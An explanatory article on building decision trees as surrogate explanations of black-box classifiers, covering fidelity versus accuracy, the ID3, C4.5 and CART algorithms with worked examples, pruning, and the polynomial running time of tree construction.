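# Decision trees as surrogate explanations of black-box classifiers: how they are built, what they cost and how faithful they are

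## Black boxes, surrogate trees and the terms used to judge them

A surrogate decision tree is a small, readable classifier that imitates another classifier whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow. Banks, hospitals and insurers use classifiers to sort people or cases into classes, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. Many of these classifiers are neural networks or large collections of trees, which nobody can usefully read line by line. To build a surrogate, an analyst gives the original classifier a set of inputs, records the class it returns for each, and fits a decision tree to the results, which produces if–then rules that a person can follow. A surrogate can be judged by how closely its rules match the original classifier's behaviour and by how much computation it takes to fit.

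### Classifiers, features and black-box access

A classifier assigns a case to one of a fixed list of classes based on its features, such as income or home ownership. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) defines this formally, using a finite set of features, each with at least two possible values, and a finite set of at least two classes. An input gives every feature exactly one value, and the feature space is the set of all such inputs. A classifier, written κ (kappa), is a function from the feature space to the set of classes. A quantity such as income fits this definition once an analyst has divided it into bands.

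A feature space with n yes/no features contains 2 to the power n possible inputs, which is eight for three features and more than a million for twenty. A dataset D is the part of the feature space for which rows are available, usually a tiny part, and m is the number of those rows. Amgoud and colleagues use a well-known dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. Even if every feature were yes/no (one, the number of legs, has more values), the feature space would contain 65,536 inputs, and the dataset would cover less than 0.2% of it.

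Black-box access to κ means that one can submit an input, called a query, and learn its class, but cannot use anything inside the classifier. Sometimes the classifier is too complex to understand from the inside, since a reader may be able to inspect the millions of numbers in a neural network and still learn nothing from them. Owners can also restrict access, and a commercial model is often available only through an interface that returns predictions, as Liu and Yang (2026) observe in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. A method that needs only queries is called "model-agnostic" because it applies unchanged to a neural network, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) or, as a medical example below shows, a human being.

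### Reading a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of tests. The tree below sorts loan applicants using three yes/no features.

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
|-- no:  APPROVE
|-- yes: Income above $30,000?
         |-- no:  REFUSE
         |-- yes: Has a guarantor?
                  |-- no:  REFUSE
                  |-- yes: APPROVE
```

Each question is an internal node, which tests one feature, and the topmost node is the root. Each endpoint is a leaf, which carries a class. To classify an applicant, one starts at the root and follows the matching branches down to a leaf. This route is called a path. An applicant who has missed a payment, earns more than $30,000 and has no guarantor ends at "refuse", so the path is also a rule to refuse any applicant who meets all three conditions. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a software tool for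 querying decision trees, uses the rule along an input's path to explain the tree's prediction for that input.

The size of a tree is its number of internal nodes, and its depth is the number of tests on its longest path. The loan tree has size 3 and depth 3. Some papers count leaves instead, which makes little difference when every test has two outcomes, because such a tree has one more leaf than it has internal nodes. Size can grow much faster than depth. *Alike Parts* (2026), a study of explanation through typical examples, includes a surrogate tree with a depth limit of 15 among its baselines. A tree of that depth with two-way tests can have as many as 32,768 leaves, but each input goes through at most 15 tests, so one path may be readable even when the whole tree is not.

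### The three-step recipe

The surrogate has its own symbol, σ (sigma), and building it takes three steps:

1. Submit each row of D to the black box κ and record the class that κ returns. If the rows came with true classes, set those aside.
2. Fit a decision tree σ to the recorded classes, using an ordinary tree-learning algorithm.
3. Report how often σ and κ return the same class, and on which inputs.

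*Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) describes the same procedure and states that the black box continues to classify in daily operation while the tree supplies the explanations. The rows of D may be the black box's training data or other data. In the version for insurers in the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, the analyst selects a new dataset for the labelling step. Because κ provides the labels, the correct answers for these inputs need not be known.

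Authors differ on how close the fit in the second step must be. Amgoud and colleagues require a consistent tree, meaning one where σ equals κ on every row of D. Applied work usually accepts some disagreement between σ and κ to get a smaller tree.

### Fidelity and accuracy

The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which σ and κ return the same class. A model's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it returns the true class. The two are easily confused because both are percentages of matching answers and often appear side by side.

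Suppose a bank reviews four past borrowers. The right answer was "approve" for those who repaid and "refuse" for those who defaulted. The surrogate σ is the loan tree above.

| Borrower | Missed a payment | Income above $30,000 | Guarantor | Black box κ | Surrogate σ | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 | no | no | no | approve | approve | refuse |
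| 3 | yes | no | yes | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |

On these rows the surrogate has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. The black box is wrong about borrowers 2 and 3, and the surrogate should reproduce both mistakes, as it does, because correcting them would make it a worse description of the bank's program. A tree that approved exactly the borrowers who repaid would have an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 50%. The table contains only four of the eight possible inputs, and the surrogate's fidelity could be lower on the other four, so a fidelity figure should be reported with the set of inputs used to measure it.

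Where σ and κ agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracies on a given set of inputs can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. If a black box is 80% accurate and its surrogate has 95% fidelity on the same inputs, the surrogate's accuracy lies between 75% and 85%. However, similar accuracy is no evidence of high fidelity, because two equally accurate models may err on entirely different inputs.

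Renard and colleagues tested surrogate trees on a black box, a random forest of 200 trees that used 134 monthly US economic indicators to classify months by whether the unemployment rate had fallen. The forest was right on 82% of the months held back from training. The surrogate trees, limited to ten nodes, agreed with the forest on 65% to 76% of those months, depending on the type of tree, and gave the true answer on 63% to 75%. The dataset had only a little over 700 rows, and the scores varied by several points from one division of the data to the next, so the ranking of the tree types means little. The gap between surrogate and forest is harder to dismiss, since even the best type of tree disagreed with the forest on about a quarter of the months.

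The distinction between fidelity and accuracy matters just as much when the black box is a person. In *Differential Diagnosis of Parotid Tumors on Ultrasound*, Pillong, Ohnesorg and colleagues (2026) asked six examiners to judge from ultrasound images whether each of 149 salivary gland tumours was benign or malignant. They then fitted a decision tree to each examiner's verdicts, without using the laboratory diagnosis in training. They measured each tree's fidelity against the examiner's verdicts and its accuracy against the laboratory diagnosis. The examiners were right in 63.5% to 90.5% of cases, and the trees, before simplification, in 57.2% to 80.0%. For a reader who wants to know how an examiner works, the contents of the trees are more interesting than these percentages. Two examiners' trees began with the patient's tumour history, and the other four with the sharpness of the tumour's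 boundary.

Some black boxes return a number, such as a risk, instead of a class, so faithfulness cannot be measured by counting matches. Liu and Yang had an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, write surrogates for 32 stroke-prediction models that it could only query. These surrogates were long sums with a median of 128 terms, not trees. The researchers measured faithfulness with R², the share of the variation in the models' outputs that a surrogate reproduces, and found a mean of 0.976. Like fidelity, this R² compares the surrogate with the model's output, not with patients' actual outcomes.

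### Global surrogates, local surrogates and replacement trees

A global surrogate describes the behaviour of κ as a whole, so it suits questions about general behaviour. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) mentions checking whether a model's decisions make sense, finding the subgroups in which it errs, and seeing how it treats a group of particular interest.

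A local surrogate describes κ only in the neighbourhood of one input. To explain a single refused loan, an analyst generates variations on the applicant's details, queries κ on each, and fits a simple model to the outputs. LIME, a method from 2016, works in roughly this way, as Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025) explain in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*. The fitted model may not hold for an applicant in quite different circumstances. A global surrogate, by contrast, may miss patterns that κ follows only in certain regions. If κ applies an unusual rule to a few young applicants, for instance, a small global tree may well omit it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) therefore recommends reporting where local and global descriptions disagree, and marking the regions where the global one is unreliable.

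Both kinds of surrogate differ from a decision tree that an organisation trains on the true classes and uses in place of the black box, although the learning algorithm may be identical and the trees may look alike. A replacement tree makes the decisions, so its paths are the actual rules and the question of fidelity does not arise. When a tree is used as a surrogate, κ still makes the decisions, and the tree's explanation of them can be wrong. It is still disputed whether anyone should rely on such an explanation in high-stakes settings when a readable model might make the decisions itself.

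### Origins and present use

The method grew out of attempts in the late 1980s and 1990s to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. By 1995 the field was large enough to have its own review, *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Many early techniques worked only on networks with a particular architecture or training method. Others made assumptions about the network's internal units, such as that each behaved roughly like an on/off switch. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm without these requirements. TREPAN needed only the network's answers to queries, to which it fitted a decision tree, and Craven and Shavlik noted that it could be applied to other opaque systems. Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone later became the basis of model-agnostic explanation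 methods, including LIME.

Surrogate trees are still commonly used. Shikuri and Fujisawa, writing about insurance and natural-hazard risk, describe decision trees as widely used global surrogates. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a score based on a decision tree trained to mimic a black-box model. The REASONX tool of State and colleagues can use a surrogate tree in place of the black box, globally or around one input, and lets users set conditions and ask what-if questions. State and colleagues caution that the tool is model-agnostic only if the surrogate's fidelity is high enough, because all the reasoning is about the tree.

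### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

An algorithm for building a surrogate tree runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is bounded by a fixed power of the size of its input, here the number of rows m and the number of features n. With 10,000 rows and 40 yes/no features, a procedure that takes m × n² steps needs 16 million steps, which is trivial for a computer. A procedure that visits every possible combination of feature values needs about 1.1 trillion. Adding one more feature doubles the second number but raises the first by only about 5%.

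A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. NP-hardness describes the general case, though, and Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice, with one major family of solvers now between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s.

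Constructing an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, so most practical tree-learning algorithms are heuristics, as Shikuri and Fujisawa note. They build a tree quickly by choosing tests that look good at the time, without guaranteeing that the tree is the best one.

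## How an ID3-style learner builds the surrogate tree

The usual way to fit a surrogate tree is to grow it from the root down, choosing at each node the feature that best separates the classes there and never revising the choice. ID3 is the classic algorithm of this kind. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, traces it to the Concept Learning System of the 1960s, which searched several tests ahead before choosing one and could need a lot of computation. ID3 replaced the lookahead with a score from information theory that was quick to compute. Quinlan wrote it to decide, from features of a chess position, whether one side was lost within a fixed number of moves.

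Quinlan published C4.5, his successor to ID3, in 1993. Leo Breiman and colleagues independently developed a similar method, CART (Classification and Regression Trees), and published it in 1984. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that CART is now the most common of the three, partly because the popular scikit-learn library implements it. All three were designed to predict real outcomes. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oracle coaching" for fitting them to a black box's predictions instead.

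### The algorithm

The procedure takes a set S of rows, each labelled with the class that κ returned, and a list of features not yet used on the current path. At the start, S is the whole dataset D and the list contains every feature.

1. If all rows in S have the same class, make a leaf with that class and stop.
2. If no unused features remain, make a leaf with the most frequent class in S and stop.
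3. Otherwise, compute the information gain of every unused feature on S.
4. Make an internal node that tests the feature with the highest gain, with one branch for each of its values.
5. Send each row down the branch that matches its value, and apply the whole procedure to the rows in each branch.

A branch may receive no rows, because D need not contain every combination of values. The original ID3 labelled the resulting leaf "null" and left inputs that reached it unclassified. Quinlan thought it better to label the leaf with the most frequent class among the rows at its parent node. In a surrogate, a leaf labelled this way is a guess about κ, because none of κ's recorded outputs is for an input that reaches that leaf.

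### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how mixed the classes in a set of rows are. If p_c is the share of rows in S that belong to class c, then

```
Entropy(S) = − Σ p_c × log2(p_c)        (sum over the classes c)
```

The unit is the bit. A set with only one class has an entropy of 0, and a set divided equally between two classes has an entropy of 1, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes/no question. Information gain is the fall in entropy when a feature A divides S into parts S_v, one for each value v:

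```
Gain(S, A) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|S_v| / |S|) × Entropy(S_v)        (sum over the values v)
```

Here |S| is the number of rows in S, so each part's entropy is weighted by its share of the rows. The gain is 0 if every part has the same class mix as S, and equals the entropy of S if every part contains only one class.

### A worked example

Quinlan illustrated ID3 with a table of 14 Saturday mornings, each labelled suitable or unsuitable for some unspecified activity. Suppose the labels in the last column are the outputs of a black box κ.

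| Row | Outlook | Temperature | Humidity | Windy | κ's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | hot | high | no | unsuitable |
| 2 | sunny | hot | high | yes | unsuitable |
| 3 | overcast | hot | high | no | suitable |
| 4 | rain | mild | high | no | suitable |
| 5 | rain | cool | normal | no | suitable |
| 6 | rain | cool | normal | yes | unsuitable |
| 7 | overcast | cool | normal | yes | suitable |
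| 8 | sunny | mild | high | no | unsuitable |
| 9 | sunny | cool | normal | no | suitable |
| 10 | rain | mild | normal | no | suitable |
| 11 | sunny | mild | normal | yes | suitable |
| 12 | overcast | mild | high | yes | suitable |
| 13 | overcast | hot | normal | no | suitable |
| 14 | rain | mild | high | yes | unsuitable |

Nine answers are "suitable" and five "unsuitable", so the entropy at the root is

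```
− (9/14) × log2(9/14) − (5/14) × log2(5/14) = 0.940 bits
```

Outlook divides the rows into three parts. Two of the five sunny mornings are suitable, which gives an entropy of 0.971. All four overcast mornings are suitable, so their entropy is 0. Three of the five rainy mornings are suitable, which again gives 0.971. The weighted average is (5/14) × 0.971 + (4/14) × 0 + (5/14) × 0.971 = 0.694, and the gain is 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. The other features have lower gains, so outlook becomes the root.

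The overcast branch is pure, so it becomes a leaf. The other two branches each have five rows and three unused features. For each branch, the learner scores those features again using only that branch's rows.

| Feature | Gain at the root | Gain on the sunny rows | Gain on the rainy rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | 0.246 | used | used |
| Humidity | 0.151 | 0.971 | 0.020 |
| Windy | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.971 |
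| Temperature | 0.029 | 0.571 | 0.020 |

On sunny mornings humidity removes all the remaining entropy, since rows 1, 2 and 8 are humid and unsuitable while rows 9 and 11 are neither. On rainy mornings wind does the same. Wind was nearly worthless as a first question for all 14 mornings, and it settles the matter completely once the learner has isolated the rainy ones. All the leaves are now pure, and the tree is finished:

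```
Outlook?
|-- sunny:    Humidity?
|             |-- high:   UNSUITABLE   (rows 1, 2, 8)
|             |-- normal: SUITABLE     (rows 9, 11)
|-- overcast: SUITABLE                 (rows 3, 7, 12, 13)
|-- rain:     Windy?
              |-- yes:    UNSUITABLE   (rows 6, 14)
              |-- no:     SUITABLE     (rows 4, 5, 10)
```

Quinlan counts eight nodes, of which three are internal and five are leaves, so the tree has size 3 and depth 2. It is consistent because σ and κ agree on all 14 rows. The tree never tests temperature, but this is only weak evidence that κ does not depend on temperature, because the four features allow 36 different mornings and the data include κ's output for only 14 of them.

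### Features with many values

Information gain is biased toward features with many values. Suppose the table included the row number as a fifth feature. Each of its 14 values picks out a single row, so every branch is pure and the gain is the full 0.940 bits, almost four times that of outlook. ID3 would split on the row number at the root and stop. The resulting tree would match κ on every row but explain nothing about how κ classifies them. *An Empirical Comparison of Selection Measures for Decision-Tree Induction* (Mingers, 1989) gives the more realistic example of a person's age in years, in a sample where no two people are the same age.

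Information gain favors features with many values because dividing one value into two finer values never lowers the gain, and raises it unless both new parts have the same class mix. Quinlan reports that researchers encountered this bias in a medical task, where the criterion selected the patient's age, divided into nine bands, although specialists considered other features more relevant.

C4.5 corrects for this by dividing the gain by the split information, which is the entropy of the division itself, ignoring the classes:

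```
Split(S, A)      = − Σ (|S_v| / |S|) × log2(|S_v| / |S|)
Gain ratio(S, A) = Gain(S, A) / Split(S, A)
```

Outlook divides the 14 mornings into groups of five, four and five, which gives a split information of 1.577 bits and a gain ratio of 0.156. Humidity divides them seven and seven, which gives exactly 1 bit and a ratio of 0.151, so outlook narrowly remains the root. The row number has a split information of log2(14) = 3.807 bits, but its ratio of 0.247 would still be the highest. The correction becomes stronger as the table grows. With two classes the gain cannot exceed 1 bit, so for 1,000 rows an identifier's ratio is at most about 0.1. Deleting identifiers before fitting is safer.

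The gain ratio has its own bias towards lopsided splits, because these have little split information. C4.5 therefore considers only tests with at least average gain, but this does not always help. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* gives an example with 20 passengers of the *Titanic*, where the gain ratio selects the test "older than 81.5". This test separates one survivor from the other 19 passengers, so a surrogate built this way would start with a rule about one person. The thesis attributes the choice to the logarithm in the entropy formula, but its own figures suggest that the cause is the division by split information, since plain gain would have split the passengers at age 18.5.

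Another remedy is to allow only two-way tests, which sort a feature's values into two groups. A feature with v values can be split this way in 2^(v−1) − 1 ways, which is more than 500,000 for 20 values. Quinlan cites reports that such trees were smaller and classified better but were harder for people to understand, which is a serious drawback when the tree's purpose is to explain.

### CART and the Gini score

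CART measures the mixture of classes with the Gini score instead of entropy:

```
Gini(S) = 1 − Σ p_c²        (sum over the classes c)
```

Gini impurity is the probability that two rows drawn at random from S, with replacement, belong to different classes. Like entropy, it is 0 for a pure set and highest for an even mixture. For the 14 mornings it is 1 − (9/14)² − (5/14)² = 0.459. CART chooses the split whose parts have the lowest weighted average impurity.

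The two scores often rank features in the same order, as they do at the root of the Saturday tree. A larger difference comes from CART's restriction to two-way splits. Applied to the 14 mornings, CART's rule first separates overcast mornings from all others and then tests humidity. The resulting tree needs six internal nodes and a depth of 4 to agree with κ on every row of D, although four two-way tests would have been enough. The ID3 tree also agrees with κ on every row, but a reader would infer different things from the two trees about which features κ uses after the outlook.

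Mingers compared several scores in four domains and found that the choice affected the size of the trees but not their accuracy. That result is old and concerned prediction on noisy data. A surrogate tree's usefulness depends in large part on its size, so the score is worth choosing carefully even if it affects only size.

### Numerical features

ID3 requires features with a fixed list of values. C4.5 and CART also accept numbers, which they turn into yes/no tests of the form "income ≤ t". Quinlan's *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* describes how the learner finds the threshold t. It sorts the rows by the feature, takes the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring distinct values, and scores every midpoint as a separate test. If the ages in a dataset include 13 and 24 with nothing in between, the candidate threshold between them is 18.5. Unlike a categorical feature in ID3,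 a numerical feature can appear several times on one path, with a different threshold each time.

A feature with N distinct values has N − 1 possible thresholds, and the more thresholds there are, the more likely it is that one of them scores well by chance. Quinlan's correction subtracts log2(N − 1)/|S| bits from the gain of a numerical test. This penalty can be large on small sets. The 20 *Titanic* passengers have 19 distinct ages, so the penalty is about 0.21 bits, which is more than the gain of the best age threshold (0.123), and the corrected C4.5 would not test age at the root.

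The corrected version also chose thresholds by gain instead of gain ratio. Across 20 datasets, its trees were on average 12% smaller than the old version's and had 4% lower error. Quinlan then added 20 columns of random values to each dataset, ten of them numerical. On these data the new trees were 34% smaller and had 10% lower error, because the old version kept splitting on the random numbers.

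Mairhöfer and colleagues note that CART shares the bias toward features with many possible thresholds. In a surrogate, this bias can make a finely measured feature prominent even though κ hardly uses it. They also tested conditional inference trees, which choose a feature with a statistical test of association before looking for a threshold. This reduces the advantage of having many thresholds. They compared 12 methods of explaining random forests on 11 simulated settings and 67 benchmark datasets. For classification, they judged both conditional inference trees and CART useful, and no method was best on every criterion.

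### What changes when a black box supplies the labels

Much of the later work on decision trees dealt with noise, meaning wrong entries in the data. Real records may contain two patients with identical features but different diagnoses, in which case no tree can fit both. Even a single wrong label can enlarge a tree. Quinlan calculates that if row 3 in the Saturday table were wrongly labelled "unsuitable", the smallest tree to fit all the rows would need 12 nodes instead of eight. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) says it is well known that trees grow larger with label noise.

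A deterministic black box always gives identical rows the same label, so a consistent tree always exists. Amgoud and colleagues prove this for any κ and any D, and show that m − 1 internal nodes are always enough. They ran ID3 on the 101 zoo animals, using the true classes as a perfect classifier's predictions, and obtained a tree that classified every animal correctly. Its root tested whether the animal gives milk.

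If κ really does classify row 3 as "unsuitable", that exception is part of κ's behaviour, even if the label looks odd, and the 12-node tree is the correct description.

The guarantee holds only if the surrogate σ has access to everything κ uses. If an analyst drops a feature or sorts incomes into broad bands, two applicants with different inputs to κ may have identical inputs to σ but conflicting labels. Labels can also conflict if κ is partly random, like a language model that samples its answers.

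A tree can fit chance patterns in the dataset even when the labels are clean. The classes in Quinlan's chess problems followed from the rules of the game, so they contained no noise. In one problem, trees grown on a random 20% of 715 positions classified just over 84% of the remaining positions correctly. A split near the bottom of a tree may rest on only three or four rows. Even if κ's answers on those rows are entirely reliable, the split can be in the wrong place for other inputs.

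### Stopping early and pruning

A learner can stop before its leaves are pure. Common rules set a maximum depth, a minimum number of rows per leaf or a minimum gain. A minimum gain is risky because, for some functions, each feature alone has zero gain even though two together determine the class. An impure leaf takes the most frequent class among its rows. State and colleagues point out that in a surrogate the share of that class is the leaf's fidelity, an estimate of how often κ gives the same answer there. If the Saturday tree stopped after outlook, the overcast leaf would have a fidelity of 100% and the other two leaves 60% each. Overall, σ would agree with κ on 10 of the 14 rows.

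Some stopping rules were designed for noisy data and work poorly for surrogates. Quinlan used a chi-square test, which compares the class counts in each branch with those expected if the feature were irrelevant, and forbade splitting on any feature whose irrelevance could not be rejected with, say, 99% confidence. On the 14 mornings, the statistic for outlook is about 3.5, and the 99% level requires 9.2. No other feature passes either. The rule would reduce the tree to one leaf, "suitable", which agrees with κ on 9 rows, whereas a tree with three tests agrees on all 14. The test is unreliable for so few rows, and such a strict test would be reasonable if the aim were to generalise from them. But the surrogate is meant to describe κ's recorded answers, and the rule discards a short tree that does so exactly.

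Readability is the better reason to stop growing the tree early. The R package iml limits its surrogate trees to a depth of 2 by default, and R Documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model* gives interpretability as the reason. With two-way splits, a tree of that depth has at most four leaves.

Pruning instead grows the full tree and then cuts it back. In reduced-error pruning, the analyst sets some labelled rows aside before growing the tree. Starting from the bottom, the procedure compares each subtree with a single leaf and replaces the subtree if the leaf makes no more errors on those rows. *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (2011) found that Quinlan's original description did not specify whether to label the new leaf from the rows used to grow the tree or from the rows set aside, and that the choice can change the result. In its example, a single leaf labelled from the rows used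 to grow the tree makes two errors, while the full tree makes three.

CART uses cost-complexity pruning, which repeatedly removes the subtrees that contribute least to accuracy for their size. This produces a series of smaller and smaller trees, from which CART picks one by its performance on fresh data or by cross-validation. *A Hybrid Environment for Syntax-Semantic Tagging*, a study of software that labels words by grammatical role, reports that pruning roughly halved the size of its trees and improved accuracy by 2–5%. However, the training text contained labelling errors, and the improvement may have come from removing branches that fitted those errors. When κ is deterministic, pruning should still give a smaller tree, but there is less reason to expect a more faithful one.

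Pruning a surrogate is easier in one respect, because κ can label as many new inputs as the analyst can submit. When each label comes from a laboratory test or a past loan, labelled rows are harder to get, and setting some aside for pruning leaves fewer for training.

### ID3's window

Because computers of the 1970s had little memory, ID3 could start with a random subset of the rows, called the window, and build a tree consistent with it. It then tested the tree on the remaining rows, added some of the misclassified ones to the window and built a new tree. It repeated this until no errors remained. Quinlan reports that a few rounds were enough for datasets of up to 30,000 rows and 50 features. The method is certain to end with a consistent tree only if the window can grow to include all of D.

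Later tests were less favourable. *Integrative Windowing*, by Fürnkranz, cites a 1988 study that advised against windowing as a way to save time. The paper also reports no significant difference in running time between C4.5 with and without windowing on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms. Fürnkranz's explanation is that every added row affects the choice of the root, so the whole tree may change in each round. Windowing did best on data without noise, which is what a deterministic black box provides. However, windowing does not save queries, because κ must label a row before the learner can check the tree against it.

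### Fitting the tree to probabilities

Many black boxes return a probability with each class. A loan model may approve one applicant with a probability of 0.51 and another with 0.99, and the class label "approve" hides the difference. To keep it, an analyst can fit a regression tree, whose leaves contain numbers. Each leaf predicts the mean of κ's probabilities for its rows, and the learner selects the split that most reduces the weighted average of the variance:

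```
Var(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ (y − ȳ)²        (y = κ's probability for a row, ȳ = mean of y in S)
```

Suppose κ gives four applicants approval probabilities of 0.51, 0.55, 0.95 and 0.99. All four have the class "approve", so ID3 makes a leaf. In a regression tree, a split that separates the two borderline applicants from the two safe ones lowers the variance of the probabilities from 0.0488 to 0.0004 and shows the reader which approvals were close. If κ returned only 0 and 1, the variance would be half the Gini score, and the regression tree would choose the same splits as CART.

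A regression tree fitted to κ's probabilities may use nodes to separate borderline approvals from safe ones. These splits don't improve agreement on the class, so the tree can have lower fidelity than a classification tree of the same size. Averaging can also change the class a leaf predicts. If a leaf contains three applicants with approval probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10, their mean is 0.37, so the leaf predicts "refuse" even though κ approved two of them.

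With more than two classes, each leaf holds one number per class. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, fitted CART trees of this kind to neural networks that recognised handwritten digits and predicted the outcomes of Connect-4 games. They used the networks' raw scores instead of the probabilities, because the probabilities of unlikely classes are so close to zero (0.000001, for example) that the differences between them are almost lost. The trees' accuracy, as distinct from their fidelity to the networks, was about 1% to 5% higher than that of ordinary trees of the same depth.

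Other methods of using probabilities were also designed for accuracy, and they can weaken the tree's link to κ. *MotherTree* (2026) draws a class at random for each row according to the teacher model's probabilities, mixes these rows with the original training data and fits CART to the result. The random draws bring back label noise, and the original labels pull the tree towards the true classes. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) obtains its probabilities by repeated cross-validation. Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, for example, train 25 models, each on four fifths of the data, to predict the remaining fifth. A tree fitted to these probabilities describes what that kind of model tends to learn from the data, which may differ from how the black box in use behaves.

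## Why building the tree takes polynomial time

An ID3-style learner scores every unused feature at every node it divides, and the number of nodes isn't known in advance. A tree that tested 50 yes/no features on every path would have about 10^15 leaves. The learner's tree is far smaller because it divides only nodes that contain rows, and there are only m rows. For n yes/no features, construction takes O(n²m) steps, which means at most a fixed multiple of n² × m, however large the dataset.

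### From one node to the whole tree

Building the tree is mostly counting. To find a feature's information gain at a node, the learner reads the class and feature value of each row at that node and adds one to the matching count. If counting one row for one feature is one look-up, a node with |C| rows and |A| features to score takes about |C| × |A| look-ups, as Quinlan points out. He puts the computation for the whole tree at the number of rows times the number of features times the number of internal nodes, and reports no exponential growth in time or memory as tasks became larger.

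In the Saturday example, the root has 14 rows and four features, which makes 56 look-ups. The sunny and rainy nodes each have five rows and three unused features, which makes 15 look-ups per node. The overcast node is pure and needs no scoring. The total is 86, while Quinlan's product gives 14 × 4 × 3 = 168, because it counts all 14 rows and all four features at each of the three internal nodes.

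Counting look-ups level by level gives a better bound. Each row follows a single path down the tree, so it sits in at most one node at any depth. The nodes at one depth therefore hold at most m rows in total, and scoring up to n features on those rows takes at most mn look-ups, however many nodes there are. A path never needs to test the same yes/no feature twice, because after the first test all the rows in a branch have the same value for it. The tree therefore has at most n levels of internal nodes, and building it takes at most n²m look-ups.

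Amgoud and colleagues arrive at the same figure by following one row at a time. The learner uses each row only at the nodes on that row's path, and a path has at most n nodes. Su and Zhang (2006), in *A Fast Decision Tree Learning Algorithm*, also give n²m as the running time of standard C4.5. They propose a variant that takes only O(mn) time but relies on a conditional independence assumption about the data.

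The learner has one feature fewer to score at each level. Utgoff (1989), in *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees*, takes this into account and adds up the levels:

```
m × n + m × (n − 1) + ... + m × 1  =  m × n(n + 1)/2
```

For large n, this is about n²m/2. The sum also holds for features with more than two values if the tree has one branch per value, as in ID3, because such a tree also uses each feature at most once on a path.

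Limiting the depth reduces the computation further, because a tree with at most d levels of tests takes at most m × n × d look-ups. The R package iml sets the limit to 2 by default, so a tree built from 10,000 rows and 50 features takes at most a million look-ups.

### A consistent tree needs at most m − 1 tests

The level-by-level count does not depend on the number of nodes, but that number is also limited. Amgoud and colleagues proved that m − 1 internal nodes are enough for m distinct rows. Their tree gives every row its own leaf and labels the leaf with κ's output for that row. One can check the m − 1 bound by starting with the smallest dataset and working up to larger ones.

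A single row needs one leaf and no tests, which agrees with m − 1 = 0. Now take a dataset of two or more rows, and suppose that the claim holds for every smaller dataset. Two distinct rows must differ in at least one feature, so test that feature. The test divides the rows into k groups, where k is at least 2 and each group is smaller than the original dataset. A group of m_i rows then needs at most m_i − 1 internal nodes, and the whole tree needs at most

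```
1 + (m_1 − 1) + (m_2 − 1) + ... + (m_k − 1)  =  1 + m − k  ≤  m − 1
```

The argument assumes only that κ gives each row one class. It would still hold if each row's class had been set by a single coin toss, so the existence of a consistent tree is no evidence that κ follows rules a reader could learn. The proof also doesn't provide a way to find a small tree, and finding the smallest consistent one is NP-hard.

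Some black boxes require all m − 1 tests. Suppose κ approves an applicant exactly when an even number of the n yes/no features have the value "yes", a rule known as parity, and suppose D contains all 2 to the power n possible inputs. Changing any one feature reverses the decision. No leaf can therefore cover two inputs without making a mistake, so the tree must have m leaves and m − 1 internal nodes.

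ID3's tree stays within the limit as long as each test divides the rows. A feature with the same value in every row at a node has zero gain, so ID3 normally does not choose it. But if every unused feature has zero gain, a tie-break could select one that leaves all the rows together. An implementation can prevent this by excluding features that do not divide the rows. Even if it does not, no path tests a feature twice, so the n²m bound still holds.

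Multiplying rows by features by nodes, with m − 1 as the limit on nodes, gives a cruder bound of about m²n. Amgoud and colleagues need nothing sharper than a limit of this kind to prove that one can also derive explanations of single decisions from the tree in polynomial time. The two bounds can differ greatly in practice:

| What the formula counts | Formula | Value for m = 10,000 and n = 50 |
|---|---|---|
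| Look-ups, with one feature fewer at each level | m × n(n + 1)/2 | 12.75 million |
| Look-ups, with all features at each level | n²m | 25 million |
| Rows × features × nodes | mn(m − 1) | about 5 billion |
| Possible inputs | 2^n | about 1.1 × 10^15 |

An ordinary computer can do 25 million look-ups in a fraction of a second. The cruder bound, m²n, is smaller than n²m when a dataset has more features (n) than rows (m). With 100 rows and 1,000 features, for example, m²n is 10 million and n²m is 100 million.

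### Whether the cost grows exponentially with height

Martin and Hirschberg (1995), in *The Time Complexity of Decision Tree Induction*, also derive a running time of O(A²N) for discrete features, where A is the number of features and N the number of rows. But they state that the time to build a tree is exponential in its height in the worst case. A tree on n yes/no features can have height n, so this statement appears to contradict the polynomial bound.

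The exponential term in their formula comes from a small fixed overhead for each node, such as the time to create it. They multiply this overhead by the number of internal nodes in a full tree of height h with V branches at each node:

```
1 + V + V² + ... + V^(h−1)  =  (V^h − 1)/(V − 1)
```

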